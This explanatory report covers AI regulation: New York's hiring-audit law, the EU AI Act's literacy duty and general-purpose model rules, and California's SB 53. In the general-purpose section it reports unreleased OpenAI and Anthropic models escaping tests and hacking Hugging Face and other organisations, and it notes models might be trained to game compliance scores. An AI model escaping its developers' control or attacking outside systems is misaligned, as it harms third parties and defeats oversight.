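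The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that scores 0.67 if the employer publishes the result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Lawmakers expected publication to lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to replace them.

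The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose two employers use the same software to decide whom to interview. Employer A gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and 30% each to experience and a recruiter's opinion. Employer B gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each. The law applies only to Employer A. Someone who applied to both would be scored by the same software but could consult an audit only for Employer A, and would have no way of knowing why.

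### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

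These figures do not show that the other 95% broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". The reasons imply very different things about the employer.

| Reason for finding nothing | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | The law does not apply |
| It does not know about the law | A breach through ignorance |
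| It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition | A correct reading, a misreading or a strategic reading |
| It is still looking for an auditor | A breach, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but has decided not to post it | A deliberate breach |
| It sends its notice to applicants by email or post | Compliance with the duty to give notice |
| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Poor compliance, since the law requires a conspicuous place |

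The researchers then wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but this can't be checked from the replies. A few of the statements that students found on company websites, however, contain a clear error. They explained that the company did not rely *solely* on automated tools, but the law also covers a tool that counts for more than any other factor.

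There is also evidence that some employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a related study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began to search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

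Even an employer that understands the law well has a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the published figures as evidence could cost much more.

A longer search found more audits but did not change the overall picture. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, appeared in those reports. The paper also found that missing data could hide bias in these audits. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true rate for women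 is 42 out of 120, and the ratio is 0.70.

### Enforcement that found one problem

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and for the first two years it mostly waited for complaints, though applicants can hardly complain about a tool they do not know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, described this enforcement as "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. When the staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

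The employers behind those 17 findings had tried to comply publicly, so they are the easiest to check. A reviewer who starts from published audits will miss any employer that wrongly decided it had nothing to publish.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools. Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, whose early priorities included algorithmic decision-making.

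Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because researchers have no count of the tools in use and so cannot compare bias before and after. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others that did the same even though the city was not enforcing the law. Dropping the tools removes the software's bias but returns hiring decisions to people, and the law does not require anyone to audit those decisions.

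### Staying outside a law and pretending to

An employer may legitimately fall outside Local Law 144. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips writes that companies whose human managers play the main part in hiring decisions "can properly note that they are not covered". The law does not apply if managers read the applications and often depart from the software's ranking.

Employer B is a harder case if it cut the score's weight from 40% to 30% to escape the audit. It has not misread the rule or broken it. It resembles the small American companies that kept their share value under $75 million to stay outside section 404. The change has some merit, since the score now matters less, but applicants lose the audit and the software is no fairer.

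An employer is plainly non-compliant if its written policy says that managers decide whom to interview, but in practice they interview whomever the software ranks highest. Its published documents would be identical to those of an honest employer, so to detect this an inspector would have to compare the software's rankings with the list of people interviewed and ask managers about the differences.

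Wright and colleagues recommend defining the scope of such laws by a tool's purpose, so that employers cannot avoid them by describing their process differently. The AI Act comes close to this for hiring. A tool that ranks applicants counts as high-risk whoever makes the final decision, and a provider that claims another tool is exempt from this category must record why. But the provider's claim affects every customer, much as one consent vendor's default settings affected thousands of websites. If the provider of a popular tool wrongly classifies it as preparatory, all the employers that bought it may skip the safeguards in good faith.

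### Waiting until software can do the compliance work

Companies that sell AI may soon be able to use AI for much of this work. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that AI systems will realistically comply with the new laws only if algorithms steer them towards compliance throughout their development and use.

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to test models, compile transparency reports, watch for security incidents and notify regulators at low cost. They therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a rule into force only once software can do most of the compliance work below a set price. The two usually disagree about regulation. O'Keefe fears that lawmakers who wait will act too late, while Frazier fears that early rules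 will push the technology in a bad direction and protect large incumbents.

Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, models that cost more than $10 million to train and substantially help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could decide whether a model was covered, for no more than $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each. The tool would also have to summarise its analysis for a human reviewer.

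Even that accuracy would leave work for the reviewer. Suppose companies test 1,000 models, two of which are dangerous enough to fall under the law. The tool would probably catch both, but it would also flag about ten of the other 998, so about ten of the 12 flagged models would be false alarms. Today's checkers for the AI Act, with their unchecked inputs and changeable answers, fall far short of that standard, though they are free products and not what the proposal has in mind.

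Cheap compliance software would help where compliance work crowds out safety work. In the earlier example, a risk team spent 75 of its 100 hours on documents, and software that wrote them could free most of those hours for risk work. The gain would be larger if the software also ran safety tests. But some of the paperwork's value came from people noticing dangers as they described them, and they may notice fewer if they only approve a finished text.

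Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discussed the main objections on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. One is that a trigger merely delays regulation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out that California has often set limits on car emissions before the technology to meet them existed, leaving manufacturers to develop it. Another objection is that the companies a law would bind have little reason to build the tool that brings it into force. O'Keefe replied that other firms would build it to sell. Frazier suggested adding a deadline, such as three years, after which the rule would apply even without the tool.

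Adding a latest start date would fix the proposal's worst weakness, which is that a dangerous capability may arrive before the software that checks for it. The paper accepts this risk. Without a latest date, companies would also have to guess when a rule would start, and some would bet that it never would. The European Commission proposed a mix like Frazier's when it wanted to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The duties would have started some months after standards and other support were ready, and by a set date at the latest, but Parliament and the Council kept only the dates.

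Rozenshtein's other objection was Goodhart's law, which the German banks' risk estimates also illustrated. Once software can read and score compliance, companies may train their models to satisfy the score rather than the purpose behind it, which would improve the report without making the product any safer.

Frazier answered that a company has no reason to game the tool, because it gets no reward for a good result and carries on as before. This is true of a rule that only requires companies to provide information, but it conflicts with the same paper's suggestion that regulators could inspect companies less often if they use an approved tool, or presume that they have complied. Either would be a reward, much like the one American courts gave employers for having an anti-discrimination policy. Under the proposal, companies that mislead the tool would not get the benefit, but catching them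 requires the kind of inspection that the benefit reduces. O'Keefe conceded that AI might exploit a badly chosen measure more aggressively than people do, and left it to lawmakers to choose better ones.

Compliance with New York's law has already been partly automated. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm built to run the law's minimum tests. Among other problems, they had difficulty with the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups. Software can calculate an impact ratio, but the employer still decides whether the law applies, which records to supply and whether to post the result.

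A regulator can guard against this by judging results with evidence that the compliance software did not produce, as the researchers in California did with insurance claims. For hiring, it could send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race. Nobody can wait to measure the harm from a model that might help to make a pathogen, so people would have to attack the model themselves, in ways its developer's software had not tried. O'Keefe and Frazier include this kind of testing by people among the tasks that automation may not make much cheaper.

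## The duty to make staff AI-literate, and the market for certificates

A recruiter who checks an AI tool's ranking protects applicants only if the recruiter knows how the tool goes wrong. The AI Act calls this kind of knowledge "AI literacy" and deals with it in Article 4. The article has applied since 2 February 2025 and binds providers and deployers of any size and at any level of risk, including a two-person shop that uses a chatbot to write product descriptions.

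### What the duty asked for

The original Article 4, reproduced in the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Organisations had to consider what their staff already knew, where the AI was used and whom it affected. The duty also covered other people who used AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors.

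The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025, set out what an organisation should do at a minimum to meet the duty. It should make sure its people understand broadly what AI is and which AI the organisation uses, work out whether it is a provider or a deployer, consider the risks of its systems, and base its literacy measures on the answers.

At the invented furniture retailer with 600 employees, the knowledge staff need would differ from team to team. Marketing staff who draft advertisements with a chatbot need to know that it can make things up, which is close to an example the Commission gives. Recruiters need to know much more, such as which applicants the CV-screening tool tends to misjudge and when to overrule it. A warehouse worker who never deals with AI falls outside the duty.

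The Commission wrote that "there is no need for a certificate", because an organisation can keep an internal record of what it has done. The organisation does not have to measure employees' knowledge, appoint an AI officer or follow a set format. But just asking staff to read a system's instructions may often not be enough.

### How a flexible duty became a quiz

Training companies turned this open-ended duty into standard products. Growth Tribe promises that its *AI Literacy & Compliance Certificate* gives customers everything they need to become AI-literate and "ensure compliance with the EU AI Act". Intelego's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes free online courses that award a PDF certificate to anyone who scores at least 80% on a final test. Intelego calls the certificate "documented proof of AI Literacy in accordance with Art. 4", though it adds that the certificate is not accredited.

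A certificate can't prove compliance by itself, because the duty falls on the organisation and depends on the systems its staff use. If a recruiter and a graphic designer pass the same quiz, at least one of them has probably learned little about their own tools.

Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026) is an unusually accurate sales page. It quotes the Commission's answer and warns that "Anyone selling you a certificate as a legal requirement is arguing loosely". It then offers a certificate as a convenient dated record. The certificate takes about 90 minutes and costs from €9.90 per employee. A company over-reads Article 4 if it buys one because it thinks the law demands it, but not if it simply wants the record.

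If the retailer bought the course for all 600 employees, it would pay only €5,940 but use 900 working hours. If only 60 of them work with AI, 810 of those hours would go to people the duty does not cover. The five recruiters, whose mistakes could keep an applicant from getting a job, would get the same 90 minutes as everyone else. They would learn more from an afternoon going through CVs that the tool had ranked badly, which would take the five of them about 20 hours in total.

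Most of the 810 hours would come out of ordinary work, so they would be wasted without displacing much safety work. The larger danger is that a manager sees 600 certificates and wrongly concludes that the recruiters can oversee the tool.

Edelman expected organisations and their advisers to define vague duties like this one for themselves. Inspectors may accept their definition, because attendance and test scores are much easier to measure than good judgement.

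Official advice also makes buying a course more attractive. *AI literacy*, the guidance on the duty from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says organisations do not need certificates, standard courses or an AI officer. But it recommends that they record the type, content and length of their measures and who took part, and an off-the-shelf course supplies all of these details even if nobody learns anything. The regulator also advises organisations to evaluate whether the measures achieved their aims, which is more useful but harder to buy.

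Lawyers' summaries could push firms in the same direction. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* correctly reports that the law requires no exams or certificates, but then states that the law requires tailored training. The Commission had said that whether training was needed depended on the organisation's systems and staff.

### Eighteen months without an enforcer

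As with the original bans, national authorities could not supervise the duty until 2 or 3 August 2026 (the Commission's answers give both dates). A firm that thought the duty itself began then was under-reading the law, which already required it to comply. TIC's en la Web's *El AI Act te exige formar en IA desde febrero* (2026) corrects this mistake for small Spanish businesses, and tells them that inspectors can now ask for evidence that they did more than email a PDF to their staff.

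Waiting was also riskier than it looked. The Commission left open whether authorities could later penalise failures going back to February 2025, replying only that the Act's bans had applied since then and that it would ensure a coherent approach. It also pointed out that someone harmed by an untrained employee's use of AI might sue under national law, although the Act creates no right to compensation.

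Some sellers made the opposite mistake and overstated the urgency of August 2026. In Journal du Net's *Formations IA* (2026), the consultant Myriam Maguer complains that personnel directors were still being invited to courses on avoiding AI Act fines, timed to 2 August, weeks after the EU had postponed the high-risk duties. She describes one director who left such a course with a ten-point checklist and a sense that he was at risk, but without knowing of what. He still could not assess the CV-sorting tool his department had used for two years. This is one anecdote, and Maguer herself advises companies on AI, but it shows how a course can attract buyers without teaching them to assess the tools they use.

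Several different figures circulate for the maximum fine.

| Claimed maximum fine for neglecting AI literacy | Who gives it | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| €35 million or 7% of turnover | Sales pitches, according to Maguer and Provimedia | This is the maximum for banned practices |
| €15 million or 3% | Maguer | This is for a list of other duties, which does not include Article 4 |
| €7.5 million or 1.5% | Annexa, a compliance website | The paragraph Annexa cites sets €15 million or 3%, and does not list Article 4 |
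| No EU-wide figure | Provimedia; MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* | Correct, because each member state sets its own penalties |

Maguer's column attacks exaggerated fines but misstates the fine for Article 4, while Provimedia, which sells a certificate, states it correctly. A source's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't reliably show which ones are false.

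These figures filled a gap left by member states, which were supposed to pass their penalty laws by August 2025. The Netherlands opened its public consultation on one only in April 2026, according to a timeline from SAIG. Germany's lower house passed its law in June. In early 2026, a Dutch firm could not have found its maximum fine in any statute. The Commission did say that penalties must be proportionate, and that they would be more likely if poor training had led to an incident.

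### What the article says now

In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty from organisations. Under its draft, reproduced by the law firm William Fry (2025), the Commission and member states would only have encouraged organisations to train staff. The EU's two data protection bodies objected and recommended keeping the duty, with any government support added to it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

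In the AI Omnibus, the European Union's amending regulation, Parliament and the Council kept a duty on organisations but softened it.

| | Original, from 2 February 2025 | Commission's proposal | In force since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | The Commission and member states | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of literacy | "Encourage" organisations to take such measures | "Take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
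| Level each person must reach | Sufficient for the context | None that binds the organisation | No specific level guaranteed |
| Help from public bodies | Not mentioned in the article | Encouragement | The Commission and member states must support organisations, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

Organisations still have to consider the same factors, such as their staff's experience and the people their AI affects. The recitals justify the change on the grounds that strict duties did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms.

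Some secondary accounts understate the change to Article 4, and others overstate it. The Future of Life Institute's guide to the amendments states that "Nothing already in force was rolled back", but Article 4 was in force and now requires less. MuchSkills overstates the change by describing it as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort, when the original article already required only an organisation's best efforts. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the online learning platform KI-Campus, correctly states that organisations must still take measures but need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of AI literacy.

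A manager who remembers only the November proposal could think the duty has gone. If the retailer acted on that belief and did nothing about its recruiters' AI literacy, it would be in breach today, though an authority would now find it harder to object to a thin course.

### Whether the training works

There is very little evidence on whether such training changes how people use AI. The European Commission has collected more than 40 examples of AI literacy programmes, but it checks them only for transparency and reliability and does not evaluate them. A firm that copies one is not presumed to comply. In a survey of eleven member states by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, only 15% of respondents had done anything to build their AI skills in the previous year, according to the software vendor Scilife. That figure does not measure whether the training worked.

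The record of compulsory training in American discrimination law is a warning, because judges came to treat an employer's training as a sign of good faith, often without asking whether it worked.

A firm could test its own course with a small experiment. The retailer could train about half of its recruiters, then give all of them 20 CVs that the screening tool had ranked wrongly, mixed with others that it had ranked well. If the trained recruiters caught 12 of the 20 mistakes and the others caught five, without overruling more of the good rankings, the course would probably be worth its cost. With only five recruiters the result would be rough, but a vendor with thousands of customers could run the same test properly. A quiz with an 80% pass mark doesn't measure this, because people can know that AI makes mistakes and still fail to spot them.

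### A vague duty or a fixed curriculum

BDA, the German employers' confederation, wanted the EU to delete Article 4. Its paper *AI at work* (2026) argues that the article creates legal uncertainty and that firms train their staff anyway, in their own interest. It also says that deployers of high-risk systems would still have a separate duty of human oversight. But that duty does not begin until December 2027, and it will not cover most older systems or any lower-risk ones.

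Civil-rights groups wanted the stronger wording back. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the new text may be less direct and harder to enforce, and staff with less training will be less able to challenge an AI system's output, for example when deciding on welfare payments. The app developers' association ACT (2026) thinks practical guidance can work better than a badly defined duty, especially for small firms, but that organisations should remain responsible for understanding the AI they use.

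None of them asks for a fixed curriculum, though one would solve some problems. A small firm would know exactly what to buy, and an inspector would know what to look for. But the law would require the recruiter and the graphic designer to take the same course, which would age quickly as the tools changed. A firm that wanted to spend an afternoon studying badly ranked CVs would have to do so on top of the official syllabus. The vague duty allows good training, though it also lets firms get by with a token course.

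Inspectors could make token courses less attractive, without any change to the law, by asking a recruiter what the CV-screening tool gets wrong and when they last overruled it, instead of asking the firm for certificates. Firms will probably buy courses if the practical examples that the Commission must now publish describe courses, but some may have people check their own tools if the examples show that instead.

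## The EU's rules for general-purpose models: phased duties and the dispute over research testing

The furniture retailer licenses its chatbot's model from a developer that has its own duties under the AI Act. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those tests.

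### What developers have to do

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, translating and programming. Its provider must document the model for the companies that build on it and, on request, for the authorities. The provider must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models don't have to provide this documentation if the model is free and anyone may use, change and share it.

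Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have heavier duties. They have to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

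Which duties apply depends mostly on how many arithmetic operations the developer used to train the model.

| Operations used in training | Consequence | How a provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²³, for a model that generates language, images or video | The Commission will usually treat it as a general-purpose model | Show that it does only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech |
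| Over 10²⁵, or 100 times as many | The Act presumes systemic risk | Convince the Commission that, exceptionally, the model poses no such risk |

The higher number is in the Act. The lower one is an indicative figure from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), so a smaller model can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

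A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore be over the threshold.

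The provider of a hiring tool can treat it as exempt from the high-risk rules by writing down its reasons. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has less freedom. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the developer can't rely on its own safeguards to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

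### When adapting a model makes a company its provider

Many companies take a model that someone else built and train it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if this further training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk.

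Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and another company adapts it with 10²³. The limit is a third of the original computation, or 2 × 10²⁴, so the second company is far below it. If that company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10²², and the same adaptation makes it a provider.

The Future of Life Institute's overview lists the lower limits without mentioning that they apply only when the original figure is unknown. A company that relied on it could take on a provider's duties needlessly. The extra work would usually be modest, because a modifier's documentation covers only its own changes. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all of the risk duties.

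### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify what a good risk assessment looks like, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety and security chapter.

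1. The developer writes a frontier framework, a document explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks.
2. It identifies the risks that a particular model could pose.
3. It analyses each risk, mainly by testing the model, and normally brings in outside evaluators too.
4. It compares the results with limits that it set beforehand, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
5. It adds safeguards against misuse and protects the model from theft.
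6. Before release, it sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
7. It tracks serious incidents and reports them.

Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the fourth step applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it. But developers set their own limits, much as banks estimate the risk of their own loans, so a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to set loose ones.

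| Position on the Code | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | By following the Code |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI | By following the Code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Refused | Meta | By other means |

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list either. Signing the safety chapter is optional for companies without the most advanced models, so the 21 signatories do not necessarily all follow it.

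Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Even if he is right, Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed. A developer that thinks refusing the Code frees it from those duties is under-reading the law. Companies that don't sign have to explain in detail how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

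Signing has its limits too. The Code is not a harmonised standard, so the authorities don't have to presume that a signatory complies.

### Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reported a similar incident, in which one of its models gained access to three outside organisations. Developers can cite four passages of the Act to argue that it did not apply to these tests.

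| Passage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market or in service |
| Article 3(63) | A model used for research or prototyping before it reaches the market is not a "general-purpose AI model" |
| Article 2(1)(a) | Providers are covered if they put an AI *system* on the market or into service, but for a general-purpose *model* only the market counts |
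| Recital 97 | Developers have no duties for a model they use purely internally, if nobody's rights are affected and the work is not essential to a product or service for others |

Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act nevertheless covers most internal use. Under Article 3(11), a developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. A model needs surrounding software to do useful work, so almost any serious internal use would meet this condition. On this reading, the Act would apply to an unreleased model that engineers in a developer's Dublin office use to write code.

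This matters because developers often use models long before they sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Pistillo also points out that the opposite reading has an odd result, since the Act would cover a weak, specialised AI tool that a developer built for its own staff but not the most powerful model it uses internally.

The argument is weaker for tests, because Article 3(11) concerns use for a system's intended purpose and Pistillo accepts that research and testing before internal deployment are arguably exempt. So the Act's application to the escaped models may depend on whether staff in the EU were already working with them or people there were already using their output.

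Article 2(8) also excludes real-world testing from its research exemption, so the Act covers such testing. An agent that breaks into a working company's computers is certainly acting outside the laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for such agents. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, which doesn't fit an unplanned escape well.

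A better argument for the Commission relies on the model's lifecycle. Under the guidelines, that lifecycle starts with the main training run, and the provider must assess and reduce risks continuously from then on. Article 52 supports this, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training has finished. If a developer tests a model in July and sells it in September, its duties would also cover the July testing.

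Developers can reply that Article 2(8) is law, whereas the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the Court of Justice has the final word. The lifecycle argument also does not cover a model that a developer neither releases nor uses for its own work.

Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The exemption is unlikely to help a company that is developing a model to sell. It might matter for a model that a company builds only to automate AI research, because the Act doesn't define "scientific research". Pistillo looks for guidance in EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to small quantities under controlled conditions. By that standard, a model that its developer failed to contain would be unlikely to qualify. The GDPR's concept of research, however, is much broader and includes privately funded technological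 development.

University researchers can wrongly assume that the research exemptions cover everything they do. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a 2025 paper, warns that the Act may apply to researchers who publish models or code on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face alongside a scientific article.

Article 2(8) probably exempts a test of a model that nobody yet uses for other work. The case against a developer is much stronger if the company later released the model or was already using it, because the Commission could then object to a poor risk assessment without showing that the test itself broke the law.

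The Commission has not settled the question. It told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to be broad, because a dangerous model is a risk as soon as it exists.

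A developer that treats its tests as exempt is therefore not misreading the Act, because neither the text nor the guidance clearly contradicts that interpretation. It may still have chosen the interpretation partly because it saves work. OpenAI and Anthropic have less room than Meta to treat their tests as exempt, because they signed a code that asks them to assess risks throughout development.

### The Commission's questions

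The Commission was in talks with both companies soon after the incidents, according to Reuters. In August it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Within days, another incident came to light in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website.

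OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Five days earlier, the Commission had convened its panel of independent scientific experts to discuss models that had escaped human control.

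No formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic had begun by 6 December, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as already investigating the two companies. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

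Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. This reasoning resembles the lifecycle argument and would let the Commission avoid claiming that the Act regulates every experiment. If the Commission opens proceedings, the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* let the companies inspect the file and respond to preliminary findings before it decides on a fine. The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of yearly sales.

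Lawyers also disagree about the Commission's powers. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can only impose fines. The Future of Life Institute's overview lists recalls among the Office's powers, and Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell's practical point is stronger, because a recall may achieve little once people have downloaded the model.

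### Whether the Code changed what developers do

The Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as a collection of state-of-the-art practices, so the leading developers already knew much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had set thresholds for models that could speed up or automate AI research before the Code appeared, and Google DeepMind has such thresholds too. The Code lists the same ability as a source of systemic risk, so in this area it mostly gave legal weight to what the companies already did. Edelman found a less open version of this process in employment law, where judges came to assess employers by the employers' own procedures.

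Before the Code, a company could change or ignore its own framework without answering to a European regulator. Signatories now have to send the AI Office a report on each model, including a high-level account of how they expect to develop it over the next six months and whether they will use other AI systems to do so. A signatory that departs from the Code loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

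The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that signatories may need time to carry out all the measures, and gives cybersecurity as its example. Signatories that only had to rename existing procedures would not need this time.

The escapes a year later show that signing the Code did not ensure that OpenAI and Anthropic could contain their models. The Code may still have prevented other incidents, but nobody knows how many, if any. There is also no evidence that writing reports took engineers away from containment. The AI Office's dissatisfaction with the first documents suggests a different problem, that companies produce documents that don't answer the regulator's questions.

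To find out whether the Code changed practice, researchers would need to compare what each developer did before and after July 2025. They could look for new tests, releases delayed because a risk was unacceptable, and newly hired security staff. Comparing a framework's wording with the Code would not be enough, because a developer can rewrite a document without changing its tests.

Meta is a possible comparison because it refused to sign the Code but has the same duties under the Act. California's frontier AI law complicates that comparison because it places similar duties on large developers whether or not they signed. Unlike the AI Act, the California law also explicitly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its own models.

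## California's frontier AI law and the dispute over OpenAI's safety framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers the most capable AI models. Developers write their own safety rules under the law, and the state can fine them for breaking those rules. A company can therefore get its obligations wrong by misreading rules it wrote itself.

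### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law aims to prevent catastrophes, defined as single incidents in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. To count, the incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

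A large developer must:

- write a frontier framework, publish it and follow it
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- publish, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months
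- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or about how it follows its framework.

The framework has to cover ten topics, including the developer's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The law does not specify how strict these measures must be, so developers set their own limits, as they do under the EU's Code of Practice. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The law gives developers a defence for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not for breaking their own frameworks.

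### The missing safeguards of February 2026

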